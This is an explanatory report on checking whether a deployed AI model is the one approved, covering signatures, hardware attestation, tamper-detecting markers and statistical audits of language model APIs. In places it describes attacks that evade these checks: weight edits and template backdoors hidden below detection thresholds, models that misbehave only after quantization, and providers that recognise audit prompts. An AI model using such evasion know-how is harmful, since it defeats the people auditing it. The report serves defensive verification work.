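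The second study also covered Maven Central, a collection of Java software that requires signatures, where 97.1% of files published in 2023 were signed. The three other collections, including Hugging Face, did not require signatures, and at most 1% of files in each were signed. A rule requiring signatures therefore probably matters more than the availability of a signing tool. Even on Maven Central, 24.0% of signatures were invalid, nearly all because of public key problems, such as keys that had expired or that the researchers could not find.

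### When the signed file is not the one that runs

Suppose the bank stops renting its language model and downloads an open one to run on its own machines. To save memory, it picks a 4-bit version that a volunteer made from the developer's 16-bit original. The developer's signature covers only the original. The volunteer can sign the 4-bit file, but that signature shows who made the file, not that the conversion is faithful.

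The bank could verify the conversion by repeating it and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers disclose enough to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, 198 contained model weights. For up to 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the original weights and the calibration data that guided the rounding. But none of the 198 recorded the computing environment that did the conversion, which Liu and Tsai's procedure also requires.

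The environment matters because of rounding. On a computer that keeps two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 is 0 if the computer rounds after the multiplication, because 1.21 becomes 1.2, and 0.01 if it rounds only at the end. Some processors round once and others twice, and the difference occasionally makes the conversion software choose another scale for a block of weights. Two conversions of the same model can therefore have different hashes even if nobody tampered with either.

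Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories and could reproduce only one from the information on the model pages. After adding the missing rounding setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they matched the weights exactly in seven of the eight files on one type of processor and in five on another. Recomputing the calibration data from its source text did not give the same values, so publishers need to supply the calibration file as well. In a separate test, one compiler setting made the conversions agree across both processors for all four formats. The setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the model they checked.

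An approximate match would leave room for tampering. If a verifier tolerates the differences that arise between environments without tampering, an attacker could hide about two million small edits in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights. A few well-placed edits can be enough to change a model's output. By editing only the numbers that represent one word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", while every edit stayed below their detection thresholds. They propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of all the inputs, and that independent parties repeat the conversion and post the results to a public log. A bank that only wants to know what it approved can more simply test and sign the 4-bit file itself.

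### Attestation by the processor

So far, an outside auditor has only the bank's statement that its server checked the file. Attestation replaces that statement with one signed by the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement (in effect a hash) of the software loaded at launch.

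In a typical exchange, the auditor sends the server a random number. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, so the bank cannot replay an old report. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved software. A server with a graphics card produces two reports, one from the main processor and one from the card.

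A measurement taken at launch may not cover weights that the software loads afterwards, so the bank can build the approved manifest's hash into the software and have it refuse any other model. A correct measurement then shows that the server is running software that loads only the approved classifier. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of its keys and the design of the chip, and someone has to have read the software to confirm that it refuses other models. Attestation describes the state of a machine, so tying a particular loan decision to that machine takes further steps.

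If the bank rents its model, it depends on the provider. Zhou and colleagues surveyed hardware and cryptographic protections and found that customers could not adopt any of them on their own. For example, a customer cannot switch on the provider's trusted execution environment (TEE) or verify its reports unless the provider opens it to checking.

### The cost of protected hardware

Confidential computing slows a model mostly because the hardware encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics card. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown below 7% for most language model queries. On an H100 card, an 8-billion-weight model produced 6.9% fewer words per second, while a 70-billion-weight model showed no measurable loss because it spends far more time computing for each piece of data it moves. The wait for the first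 word grew more, by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models. Most of the team work at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith found larger slowdowns on a rented Google Cloud server. At a fixed rate of requests, total output fell by 15% for a 7-billion-weight model and 17% for a 30-billion-weight one. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed; the figures here are recalculated using the faster one, to match Zhu and colleagues.) The larger model slowed more in this test, perhaps because it uses only about a tenth of its weights for each word. The Mozilla researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

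Software explains much of the variation. On NVIDIA's newer B200 cards, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of speed of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the card takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, and producing one word can take around 180 instructions. In a synthetic test, the protected system took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when the processor sent instructions one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into a single submission. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure. For a bank that drafts a few thousand memos a day, even the larger slowdowns would probably be acceptable.

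### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service in which customers' devices check the software on servers that run language models too large for a phone. The main purpose is to keep users' data private, but the mechanism also establishes what software is running. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestations from a set of servers and compares their measurements with a public append-only log of software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a listed release can read it.

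The servers accept only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list of permitted code while a server is running. They have no remote login for administrators, and the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. Apple also promises to publish every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log so that researchers can inspect it. Until then, phones may rely on software that no outsider has examined. Apple cannot remove the entry without detection, which would make a bad release hard to deny.

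Users still have to trust Apple for the chips, the signatures and the phone software that does the checking. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, the first outside its own (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). This version combines protected modes on NVIDIA graphics cards and Intel processors with a Google security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). It shows that the approach can work on hardware that other companies can buy, but it also adds three manufacturers that users must trust.

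### Physical attacks

Since 2025, several research teams have reported attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the server. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory to read or alter the data passing through. In some cases, the researchers recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Until the manufacturer revokes such a key, anyone who has it can produce a valid attestation for software that never ran.

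Attestation is still useful against remote intruders, other customers of the same cloud and administrators who never touch the machine, but these attacks weaken it against whoever owns the building. Asad and Grunseid say that the hardware also shuts out people with physical access, which now looks too strong. The problem is serious for the bank's classifier, because the bank has physical access to its own servers and is also the party whose claim the auditor wants to check. The auditor would have better evidence if the classifier ran in a data centre that the bank's staff cannot enter, run by an operator with no interest in the loan decisions.

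Apple planned for physical attackers from the start. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, seals the case with a tamper switch, and inspects the machine again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a small group of servers can read it, and the group is chosen without knowing who the user is. An attacker who compromises one server can therefore read only a small share of requests and cannot target a particular person. These measures make an attack expensive and easier to notice, but they do not restore the guarantee for a server that someone has opened.

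### Behaviour, later changes and settings

A valid signature does not show how a model behaves, and CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The deployer can address this by attaching the test results. The people who ran the January test can sign a statement that gives the manifest's hash, the test data and the scores, so that nobody can later present the report as describing another version. Signing makes the testers answerable for the statement, though it could still be false. The tests must also use the version that will run, because attackers can prepare a 16-bit model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. Liu and Tsai point out that repeating the conversion would reproduce the attack.

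A check at loading misses any later change to the weights, including bit flips in memory. Gan and Ghodsi's system, for example, covers tampering only until the model reaches the graphics card. To catch later changes, an operator can rehash the weights in memory at intervals. If the bank does this every hour, it will detect a lasting change after at most about an hour of affected decisions, but it will miss a change that someone makes and reverses between two checks.

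Settings outside the signed files can also change. The check by Su and colleagues, for example, missed a raised temperature and an altered chat template. Liu and Tsai want the template in the signed manifest, since an attacker can hide a backdoor there without touching the weights. The bank should add the system prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the serving software, although every legitimate rewording of the prompt will then need a new signature. Some settings arrive with each request, so the manifest cannot fix their values in advance. A phone using Private Cloud Compute, for instance, sends its choice of model and settings along with the prompt. The manifest can instead specify a permitted range for such settings, such as a temperature between 0 and 0.3, and the attested software can reject any request outside it.

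## Can test inputs reveal that a classifier has been altered?

Suppose the bank moves its loan classifier to a cloud company's servers. The company returns only "approve", "decline" or "refer to a person" for each application. It offers no attestation, and asking it for a hash would prove little. As He, Zhang and Lee point out in *VerIDeep* (2018), a dishonest provider can present the original model for inspection while serving a different one. But the bank still has a reference copy, so it can send the same application to both copies and compare the labels. The difficulty is finding applications that an altered copy would label differently.

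### Decision boundaries and markers

A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions with different labels. The border between two regions is a *decision boundary*, and altering the weights moves it. Consider a toy classifier that approves an application if

0.50 × a + 0.30 × b > 1

where a and b are two figures from the applicant's accounts. One applicant has a = 4 and b = 2, for a score of 2.6. Another has a = 1.4 and b = 1.01, for a score of 1.003. The classifier approves both. If someone lowers the first weight to 0.49, the scores fall to 2.56 and 0.989, and only the second applicant's label changes. That application is the better test input because it lies so close to the boundary.

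*TamperNN* turned this idea into a detection method. Le Merrer and Trédan call two models distinguishable if at least one input gets different labels from them. If no such input exists, a test that uses only labels cannot tell the models apart, however much their weights differ. Nobody can try every input, so a checker can only establish whether two models agree on a chosen set. A single input whose label changed under every possible alteration would be ideal, but Le Merrer and Trédan think finding one is very unlikely, so they use a secret set of inputs called markers. The owner stores the markers with the original model's labels, and if the deployed model later labels any of them differently, it has been changed.

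They compare four ways of choosing markers for an image classifier:

- **Ordinary test images**, picked at random, serve as the baseline.
- **Random grids** are images in which each pixel is randomly black or white. Training and tampering both aim to preserve accuracy on realistic images, so boundaries far from such images are freer to move. The checker needs to know only the input format.
- **Weight-sensitive images** are test images whose label changes when the checker adds a small random number to every weight of the reference copy.
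- **Boundary images** are test images that the checker has shifted slightly, in the direction that increases the model's error, until the label just changes.

### How many markers a check needs

Let p be the probability that one marker changes label after a given alteration. The marker misses the alteration with probability 1 − p. If the markers are independent, all s of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^s, so

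probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^s

To reach a detection probability c, the checker needs

s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Detecting an alteration with 99% probability takes 7 markers if each has a probability p = 0.5 of revealing it, 44 if p = 0.1 and 459 if p = 0.01. Markers that are more likely to reveal an alteration therefore require far fewer queries. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 for p = 0.5 and 458 for p = 0.01, but six markers at p = 0.5 reach only 98.4%.)

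Le Merrer and Trédan measured p on three small networks of different designs that read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They rounded the weights to 8 bits, set small weights to zero, retrained the networks on 300 images, and embedded an owner's watermark. These changes lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Ordinary test images changed label less than 2% of the time in every case, and sets of 100 failed to detect some of the rounded models. Boundary images changed label most often on average. On one network, 79% of them changed after the removal of small weights and 86% after watermarking. Random grids came second, even though making them requires no knowledge of the model.

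The fifth change was a backdoor in a separate digit classifier. It changed the labels of 45.6% of random grids and 5.2% of ordinary images. With ten markers, the formula gives a detection probability of about 99.8% for random grids and 42% for ordinary images. The checker did not need to know the trigger, because the backdoor had also moved decision boundaries elsewhere.

Very small changes escaped detection. When the researchers set the smallest weights of one network to zero, its accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of two images in 10,000, and no marker changed. With a slightly lower cut-off for zeroing weights, they found no test image whose label had changed, although the weights were measurably different. Other, unidentified inputs might still have revealed the change.

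They then tested five much larger image models, with 4 million to 144 million weights, on photographs of faces. Removing small weights again changed the labels of weight-sensitive images more often than those of ordinary images, by a factor of up to 15. This part tested only that alteration and these two kinds of marker, so it does not show that the results for boundary images or backdoors hold for large models.

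### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues had already published a more direct way to construct markers. If someone changes the weights W by a small amount Δw, the output f for an input x changes by approximately

(∂f/∂W) × Δw

The checker does not know Δw in advance, and so looks for an input that makes the other factor as large as possible:

v = the x that maximises ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of squares over all outputs and all the weights considered. The search starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels in small steps. It stops before the image looks noticeably different, so that a provider is less likely to recognise it as a test. He et al. call the result a *sensitive sample*.

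One sample can miss changes in part of the network. If a neuron outputs zero for that sample, the weights leading out of it are multiplied by zero, so altering them doesn't change the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidate samples and repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face recognition model, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons they considered.

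A single sample detected a backdoor in that model 94.1% of the time from the label alone, and three samples detected it every time. Compression of a different image classifier from 32-bit to 8-bit weights was harder to detect. One sample detected it 50.3% of the time, three samples 95.2% and ten samples 99.96%. If the service returned the three most likely labels in order, one sample detected the compression every time. Adding a probability did not necessarily help. When the service returned the top label's probability to two decimal places, one sample detected the compression 49.8% of the time, because most of the probabilities rounded to 100%.

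For these results, He and colleagues calculated sensitivity only for the last layer's weights, arguing that all existing attacks had to change that layer. But the bit flips described earlier can hit any layer.

### Fragile watermarks

A model watermark is usually meant to prove ownership, so it has to survive retraining and compression. A *fragile watermark* should instead break when the weights change. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) covers nearly twenty studies and uses the term broadly enough to include sensitive samples.

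Some fragile watermarks are embedded in the model's weights. One scheme hides a hash of the model in places where small edits barely affect accuracy. Others divide the weights into blocks so that the owner can tell which block changed, and a few can also restore the model's performance. However, the checker has to read the weights, which *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) notes is impossible through a cloud interface. An owner who can read the weights could also detect changes by comparing an ordinary hash, so these watermarks are mainly useful for locating and repairing damage.

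Other watermarks work through queries. The owner retrains the model to give chosen inputs set labels that later changes to the model easily disturb. Retraining may affect the model's performance, so the bank would have to embed the watermark before the January test or test again afterwards. Sensitive samples avoid this problem because they don't change the model.

A *semi-fragile* watermark tolerates harmless compression and breaks only under malicious changes such as backdoors. It would suit a bank whose contract lets the provider compress the classifier. But Gao and colleagues warn that the settings separating harmless from malicious changes are hard to choose for different situations.

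One of the most sensitive designs uses pairs of inputs. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, move an image across a decision boundary in tiny steps and keep the versions from just before and just after the crossing. If the boundary moves in either direction, one of the two should change label. After a backdoor attack on three image classifiers, 93% to more than 99% of the pairs detected the change, compared with at most 3.2% of ordinary images. Some pairs also detected retraining so slight that no ordinary image changed label.

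However, the design requires more than a label from the service. A secret key determines an extra layer that turns the model's scores for all classes into a choice between two, so the checker needs either those scores or a provider willing to run the layer. Precision is another obstacle. For two of the three classifiers, the last steps were one millionth of the full brightness range, whereas an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004 of that range. Saving a pair in such a file would usually make its two images identical. A loan application that records income in whole dollars limits precision in a similar way.

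### Newer markers and an independent comparison

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place markers where several regions meet. Their method, IBSF, adjusts an image until the model gives K labels nearly equal probability. They prove that the expected sensitivity of such a marker is log K if tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction. In one test on a ten-class image classifier, an attacker altered the model to change the label of a single chosen image. One marker detected this 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. Five markers detected every alteration the researchers tried when K was large enough, using labels alone. The bank would gain less because its classifier has only three labels, so K cannot exceed 3.

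*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also looks for steep boundaries, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, and spreads the markers over many of them. Both methods need the original weights to create the markers. *PublicCheck* (2022) does not, so end users and third parties can make their own. Bai and colleagues see little practical benefit in this, because the owner can create markers and give them to a trusted third party. They also point out that if someone has altered the model before a user makes markers from it, the markers will record the altered behaviour as correct.

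Each of these papers tested its own method on its own set of changes. *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, published in November 2026, compares five methods on the same 270 altered image classifiers. The fifth, MiSentry, chooses markers that distinguish the original from deliberately modified copies. The table gives the percentage of inputs whose label changed when the provider did not hide the alteration.

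| Change | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | MiSentry | *PublicCheck* | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight retraining of the last layer | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.46 | 15.47 | 21.36 |
| Change aimed at one image | 0.86 | 18.88 | 4.48 | 5.61 | 13.19 | 18.95 |
| Backdoor | 6.44 | 30.61 | 38.71 | 49.76 | 76.25 | 79.42 |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.33 | 0.03 | 10.02 | 25.74 | 47.24 | 48.01 |
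| Quantization to 4–8 bits | 21.09 | 18.76 | 43.02 | 51.72 | 61.04 | 66.39 |
| Removal of 5–40% of the weights | 11.61 | 9.68 | 28.06 | 40.84 | 61.39 | 62.04 |
| Average | 7.09 | 12.99 | 20.80 | 29.35 | 45.76 | 49.36 |

SDBF did best in every row, but its average of 49% is far below the 91% to 96% that its developers reported for single markers on one large set of images. Differences in the tests probably explain part of the gap. The developers' bit flips left the model unable to classify anything properly, while the new study chose flips that changed as few predictions as possible. The new study also had to rebuild SDBF from its description, and its version may be weaker than the original.

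Surprisingly, sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images on four of the six changes, including retraining of the last layer, which they are meant to protect. This is probably because a sample's outputs can be very sensitive even when the sample is not near a decision boundary, in which case the scores move but the label stays the same.

If every altered model had the average rate for its row, the checker would need three SDBF markers or 70 ordinary images for a 99% chance of detecting a backdoor. Detecting a change aimed at one image would take 22 markers or 534 ordinary images. Detecting quantization would take only five markers or 20 ordinary images, but this row includes severe rounding to 4 bits, and 8-bit versions alone would be harder to detect.

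### Are the markers independent?

The formula for s markers assumes that markers miss changes independently. Published results allow a rough check of this assumption. In tests by Gao and colleagues, one older kind of marker detected a backdoor 62.5% of the time. Independence predicts 85.9% for two markers, and random pairs achieved 86.1%. A different kind of marker detected slight retraining of another model 27.4% of the time. Independence predicts 47.2% for two, but pairs achieved only 36.3%. He and colleagues chose samples to complement one another, and two of these detected the compressed model 84.7% of the time, compared with the 75.3% that independence predicts.

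Averaging p over different kinds of change causes larger errors. Sensitive samples have an average rate of 13% in the table, so the formula gives a 75% chance of detection with ten markers. Against flipped bits, their rate is 0.03%, and ten markers would detect the change about 0.3% of the time. The bank should therefore calculate s separately for each kind of change it fears, using the lowest plausible p. Mixing several kinds of marker would also reduce the chance that they all miss the same alteration.

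### Can an unaltered model fail the test?

Rounding differences can cause false alarms even when a classifier is deterministic, although He and colleagues claim that sensitive samples raise none. The cloud company may use different processors from the bank, and, as with the quantized files, two processors can round the same calculation differently. Most inputs are too far from a boundary for this to matter, but markers are chosen to be close to one. Markers that are more sensitive to tampering therefore also tend to be more sensitive to harmless rounding.

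If each marker has a 0.1% chance of changing label on an unaltered model, a check with 50 independent markers raises a false alarm 4.9% of the time. The bank can reduce this rate by running the reference copy on several types of processor and discarding any marker whose label varies. It could also require two changed labels before raising an alarm, though this would take more queries.

*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends sensitive markers to language models, but when a service samples its answers randomly, a checker must use statistical tests rather than compare single labels.

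Markers react to approved updates as well as attacks, so the owner must create new ones after every update, as He and colleagues note. The bank's April retraining would make the January markers useless.

### Can the markers stay secret?

The provider sees every marker the bank sends, so a marker is fully secret only until its first use. A provider that knew the whole set could alter the classifier while preserving the expected labels. Bai and colleagues tested how much knowing some markers helps an adversary evade a check that uses others. They trained altered models to keep the original labels on 1,000 IBSF markers. Those markers then detected nothing, but a separate set made by the same method lost only about 10% of its detection rate. This favours fresh markers over a fixed list, and fresh markers are quick to make. On a single graphics card, one IBSF marker took 0.17 seconds for a small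 model and 8.4 seconds for one with 306 million weights. At the slower rate, 1,000 markers would take less than two and a half hours.

Keeping the test inputs secret is not enough if the provider recognises them as tests. According to *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, all five kinds of marker can then lose their advantage over ordinary images.

The bank can instead test the classifier with the real applications it sends the company every day. After the labels come back, it can pick some applications at random and run them through its reference copy. The company cannot single these out, because the bank has not yet chosen them when it sends them. This method needs a larger sample, as the figures for ordinary images suggest, but the result applies directly to the bank's customers. If the company had changed the labels of 1% of applications, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them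 95% of the time. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one application in 100,000. To be sure of catching it, the bank would have to recheck every application, and it would then be running the classifier itself.

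## Can a customer tell whether a language model service runs the advertised model?

The bank can recheck its classifier by comparing labels. The language model it rents is harder to check, because the advertised model can produce different memos from identical requests. The bank therefore has to compare how often the service gives each possible answer with how often the advertised model would, and it can only estimate these frequencies from samples.

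Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. One defaults to a temperature of 0.7 and another to 1.0. Some store the weights at 8 bits or add their own standing instructions. Each choice changes how often certain answers appear, even though the model is the advertised one.

Service integrity, as Zhou and colleagues define it, requires that for every request x, the distance D(S(x), M*(x)) between the served and the contracted distribution of answers not exceed the tolerance ε. The customer never observes D, because it sees only single answers drawn from S(x) and can draw from M*(x) only if it has the weights or another service that it trusts. A practical test can cover only a sample of requests. The definition also requires correct billing, which comparing answers cannot verify because services charge for hidden tokens. Reasoning models produce these tokens while working through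 a problem before answering, and the hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Some models have open weights, which anyone can download. A customer of such a model can run its own reference copy, send the same prompts to both, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference as

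distance = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

where A is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Their preferred similarity measure (the *kernel*) counts the positions at which both answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns plain text.

Suppose the reference copy returns "cash flow is strong" and "cash flow looks strong", while the service returns "cash position is weak" and "cash position looks weak". The two answers within each pair agree in three positions. An answer from one source agrees with an answer from the other in 1.5 positions on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the same model had produced all four answers, they would typically agree as much between sources as within them, and the distance would be close to zero.

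Random variation keeps the distance above zero, so the test needs a threshold. The customer can draw two samples from the reference copy, compute the distance between them, and repeat this many times. A threshold that exceeds 99% of these distances gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided that an honest service uses the same settings as the reference copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few customers would mind that difference. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

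In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints, each being one model offered by one provider. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies, and the test accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights. It flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar per endpoint. Some differences were large. On one task, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

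### Why a difference does not prove fraud

A flagged endpoint may still run the right weights. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, but a lower temperature could explain that as well as a different model could. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together AI quantized its models. Together AI still passed every test, so the results don't show which companies made changes.

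*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that model equality testing can raise false alarms when only the system prompt changes. In tests on five small open models with unchanged weights, a system prompt consisting of a single space caused the method to flag three models, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens caused it to flag four.

Such changes are common. Services report how many tokens they charge for, and a customer can count the tokens it sent. Wang and colleagues compared the two numbers at 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. At 44% of them, the reported count did not fit the model's official template, and some of these endpoints had added hidden system prompts. A hidden prompt may matter to the bank because it could change the memos, but this is a different problem from model substitution.

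### Ranking one answer per prompt

A provider can also evade model equality testing by recognising ten copies of an unusual prompt and answering them with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt only once and take their prompts from ordinary conversations. The customer generates many answers to each prompt with a reference copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them.

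The test ranks answers by a score. At every position in an answer, the reference copy orders all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens hold in these orders, so an answer made of unlikely tokens scores high. If the service's answer scores higher than 63 of 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.63. If the service runs the same model at the same settings, its ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that are unlikely under the reference copy, which pushes the ranks towards 1, while a lower temperature pushes them towards 0.

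A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how uneven n ranks are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

where r(i) is the i-th smallest rank. Two ranks of 0.25 and 0.75 are perfectly even and give 0.04, while 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.50. A real audit uses many more prompts and flags the service if ω² is larger than chance would produce 95% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues found that the rank test had higher power than model equality testing in every scenario they tested, including services that mixed genuine and substituted answers. But they used the same sampling settings for the service and the reference model, which a customer often cannot do. In the system-prompt experiment by Wang and colleagues, the rank test raised 8 false alarms in 15 cases, compared with 10 for model equality testing. With the longest prompt, the rank test flagged all five models.

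### Allowing for honest settings

*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution, in which a provider answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. It starts from the fact that honest services also differ from one another. It assumes that a change of settings shifts all the answers somewhat, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out strongly.

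The test needs one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts, plus the weights of the advertised model. It first measures how surprising each answer is to that model. The *surprisal* of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Some surprise is normal, so the test subtracts the amount that the model's own probabilities predict:

z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of variances)

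Both sums run over the tokens of the answer. In the memo example, "moderate" had a probability of 73% and "high" had 27%. Their surprisals are 0.31 and 1.31, the expected surprisal is 0.58, and the variance is 0.20. If this choice came up four times in an answer and "high" appeared each time, the excess would be 4 × (1.31 − 0.58) = 2.92 and z would be about 3.3.

If a provider uses a higher temperature, every answer looks more surprising. The test therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which the z values of all 200 answers add up to nearly zero. If that temperature were 1.5, the z of the answer above would fall to 2.8. Occasional substitution barely affects this fit. In one setting, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

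The test then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that differ in temperature, word cut-offs, standing instructions, precision and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them stay at or below. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so roughly eight of those must have z above 3 to trigger the alarm.

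TokenRhythm tested 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 0.069. It classed the endpoints as honest based on the providers' own descriptions and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody confirmed which weights they ran. The next table gives the power at 10% substitution and 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

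| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
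| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. In one of them the test never raised an alarm, and its power stayed at or below 0.07 even with 400 requests or with 25% substitution. The same substitute from another provider was much easier to detect, so how a provider serves the substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

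Under the same calibration, model equality testing and the rank test had no power against 10% substitution on short answers. Their thresholds had to be high enough to accept the most unusual legitimate configuration, which has a larger effect than replacing a tenth of the answers. TokenRhythm adapted both tests, and at first gave model equality testing only two answers per prompt instead of ten. A separate check with ten answers on the Qwen model also found no power at substitution rates of up to 25%. The company designed the new method and ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

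The calibration works only for settings the auditor included. When TokenRhythm left out the repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate at the endpoint of Qwen's own developer rose to 0.269. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list of settings can also be too broad. It includes weights at reduced precision, and the three endpoints that served Qwen at 4 bits almost never set off the alarm. A bank that paid for 16 bits would have to remove reduced precision from the list, and the published results do not cover that case. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics card.

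### Tool choices and coding agents

Many language models now work as agents, calling other programs, or *tools*, to carry out a task. Some services return only the tool call, so an auditor cannot test the wording of a reply. *AgentProv* compares tool choices instead. The auditor runs 20 situations 50 times each, and in each situation the model can choose among tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs. Models consistently choose some of these tools more often than others, and a short change to the system prompt rarely alters this pattern.

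The test measures the distance between the service's choices and those of a trusted copy. It told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. It raised one false alarm in 15 cases with altered system prompts. Of nine live endpoints, it passed seven, while model equality testing passed one and the rank test passed two. Nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints ran, so it is unclear which test is right. Wang and colleagues warn that a failed test does not prove substitution or misconduct.

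Partial substitution is a serious weakness of this method. With one pair of models, a provider could send half the requests to the cheaper model and still pass, and with another it could send 60%. Imitation was less effective at evading the test. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices in 48 situations. It passed in those but failed in 12 new ones, so auditors should keep some situations secret and replace them regularly.

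*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies services that write and run code for programmers. Providers of these services may legitimately switch a model's reasoning on or off, which can change its behaviour more than a substitution does. On a service advertised as Qwen3.5-27B, three permitted set-ups behaved less like the default than three altered versions of the model did, so no tolerance around the default can accept the permitted set-ups and exclude the altered models. When an audit that compared services against a single default set-up grew from one batch of tasks to four, the average false alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample detects harmless differences more reliably.

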